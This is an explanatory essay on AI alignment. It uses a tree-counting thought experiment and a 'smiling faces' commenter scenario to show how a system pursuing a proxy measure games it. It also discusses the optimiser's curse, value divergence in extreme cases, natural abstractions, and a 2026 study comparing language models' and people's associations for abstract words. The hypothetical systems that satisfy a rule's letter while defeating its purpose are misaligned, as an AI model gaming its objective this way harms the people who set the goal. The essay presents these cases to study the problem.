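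Suppose a government tells a system to maximise the number of trees on a hectare of land. It uses the forest inventories' rule and counts every woody stem more than 10 cm thick at breast height. Suppose also that the hectare can support living stems with a total cross-section of 30 m² at that height, however the system divides it up. If every stem has a diameter of *d* metres, the number of stems is

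30 / (π*d*² / 4).

| Thickness of each stem | Stems on the hectare |
|---|---|
| 40 cm | 239 |
| 20 cm | 955 |
| just over 10 cm | about 3,800 |

The system therefore fells a wood of large oaks and grows thin poles instead. Growth above breast height adds nothing to the count, so if shorter poles need less water, the system will cut them all off at 1.4 m. The government ends up with about 3,800 leafy poles and no plant that most people would call a tree.

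The rule worked well in ordinary woods, where most stems of that thickness belong to trees. It fails here because the system looked for the easiest way to satisfy it. This is Goodhart's law: a measure tends to become unreliable once someone aims at it. Other rules would fail in different ways. If the government required a height of 8 m, the system would put up poles slightly taller than that. If the government counted each connected root system as one tree, the system could raise the count by digging trenches that divide Pando's roots.

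A learned concept without a cut-off can fail too. Under the two-curve formula, the odds that a plant is a tree are about 5,700 to 1 at a height of 12 m and about 260 billion to 1 at 100 m. The formula depends only on height, so a system that used it to search for the most probable tree would rank a 100 m steel mast above an ordinary oak.

Wentworth could reply that the concept is the whole curve for trees, not the formula that separates them from shrubs. A system told to produce typical trees would aim for the middle of the curve, near 12 m, where the model best matches people's judgments. It would still need to know about more than height, or it might build 12 m masts. This approach is also less useful for values, because people usually want their lives to go better than is typical, and the system would have to judge what counts as better in situations nobody has experienced.

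A commenter on Wentworth's argument described how this might go wrong. In the data a system learns from, satisfying people's values may coincide with dopamine in their brains, the curve of their lips when they smile, and presses of a reward button. A concept that mixed these together could work well in ordinary cases, but the commenter expected that a powerful system pursuing it as far as possible would produce something like a universe covered in tiny smiling faces.

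Searching through more options makes the best-looking one more overrated, even when errors are random and unbiased. Suppose a forester compares 100 planting plans that are all equally good, and each of her estimates is typically off by 10%. The plan that looks best will seem about 25% better than it is. A system that compared a trillion such plans would overrate its favourite by about 70%, because it would pick the plan it had overestimated most.

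Two people can also agree in ordinary cases and disagree in extreme ones. One participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay observed that almost nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, so people's concerns overlap a good deal. But if Alice could rebuild whole galaxies as she liked, Bob might hate the result as much as if a machine had filled them with paperclips. Another participant replied that politics shows people's values diverging in ordinary situations too. Either way, everyday agreement is weak evidence of agreement in extreme cases, and a system that learned from ordinary behaviour might not find out where people would disagree.

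The danger depends on how hard the system searches and how far it may go beyond tested cases. One reader of Steiner's essays concluded that we should study values like any other difficult empirical subject, and not trust a model of them outside the range where we have tested it. A tree-planting system that could create only woods like existing ones would never produce the field of posts, but it would also miss any good outcome unlike those woods.

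### One abstraction or a short list

John Maxwell, commenting on Wentworth's work, distinguished two versions of the idea that minds converge on the same concepts. In the stronger version, a given subject has one definitive abstraction, and people and machines will both arrive at it. In the weaker version, there is a fairly short list of useful abstractions, so a machine that learns many of them will probably learn ours too.

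Differences between cultures count against the stronger version more than the weaker one. Polynesian sailors navigated with concepts that modern sailors would find hard to follow, but both sets of concepts might be on a short list determined by the sea and stars. Similarly, the list for plants might include the English category of trees, the Samal category of plants with useful wood, and the botanist's clones and species. Choosing one of ten candidates would take only about 3.3 bits of information, which a few well-chosen examples could provide.

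The weaker version is more plausible for trees, and it still makes Wentworth's hopes for values reasonable. But someone would still have to choose from the list. What people value and what they say they value would probably both be on it, and examples based on what people say would favour the wrong one. The list for values might also be longer. Another commenter thought that a concept such as justice depends on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history, so other minds would have less reason to share it than the concept of a tree.

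### What people and models associate with abstract words

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) compared 21 language models with people on words such as "justice" and "theory". In the first experiment, each model listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, and repeated the task about ten times. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social matters, and verbal associations. For each category, Chlapanis and colleagues correlated its share of a model's answers with its share of people's answers across the nouns, then averaged the four correlations.

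The best model reached 0.375, against an estimated 0.974 between two groups of people. Larger models generally did no better. The models resembled one another more than they resembled people, and the leading ones gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did. The people had responded to German words and the models to English translations, which could explain some of the gap. But a second experiment, using 236 other abstract words and different categories, gave a similar result. The best score was 0.36, and the human ceiling was 0.91.

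These ceilings come from comparing group averages, which hide much of the variation between individuals. About 30 people answered for each word in the second experiment. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, a ceiling of 0.91 implies that one person's answers would correlate at only about 0.48 with another group's average. A model that answers ten times is not quite comparable to one person or to thirty, so the fairest ceiling is probably in between. The best model would still fall short of that ceiling, but by less than it falls short of the group ceilings.

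The gap also appears for concrete words. On 119 of them, the best model scored 0.53, while the human ceiling was above 0.9. When the models instead rated 751 nouns on 14 stated dimensions, such as colour and morality, the best reached 0.76. The paper gives the human ceiling for that task as about 0.89 in its main text and 0.78 in an appendix, so the best model was either somewhat below people or nearly level with them. The models therefore seem to have information about these dimensions that they don't use as people do when listing associations freely.

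Neither task tests which things a word applies to. A carpenter might associate "tree" with planks and a birdwatcher might associate it with nests, although they call the same plants trees. A model could likewise associate "justice" mainly with different words than people do and still agree with them about which verdicts are just. It could also share their associations but disagree about the verdicts. To find out whether a model agrees with people, researchers would have to ask both to judge the same cases, including some much more unusual than any that courts have heard.
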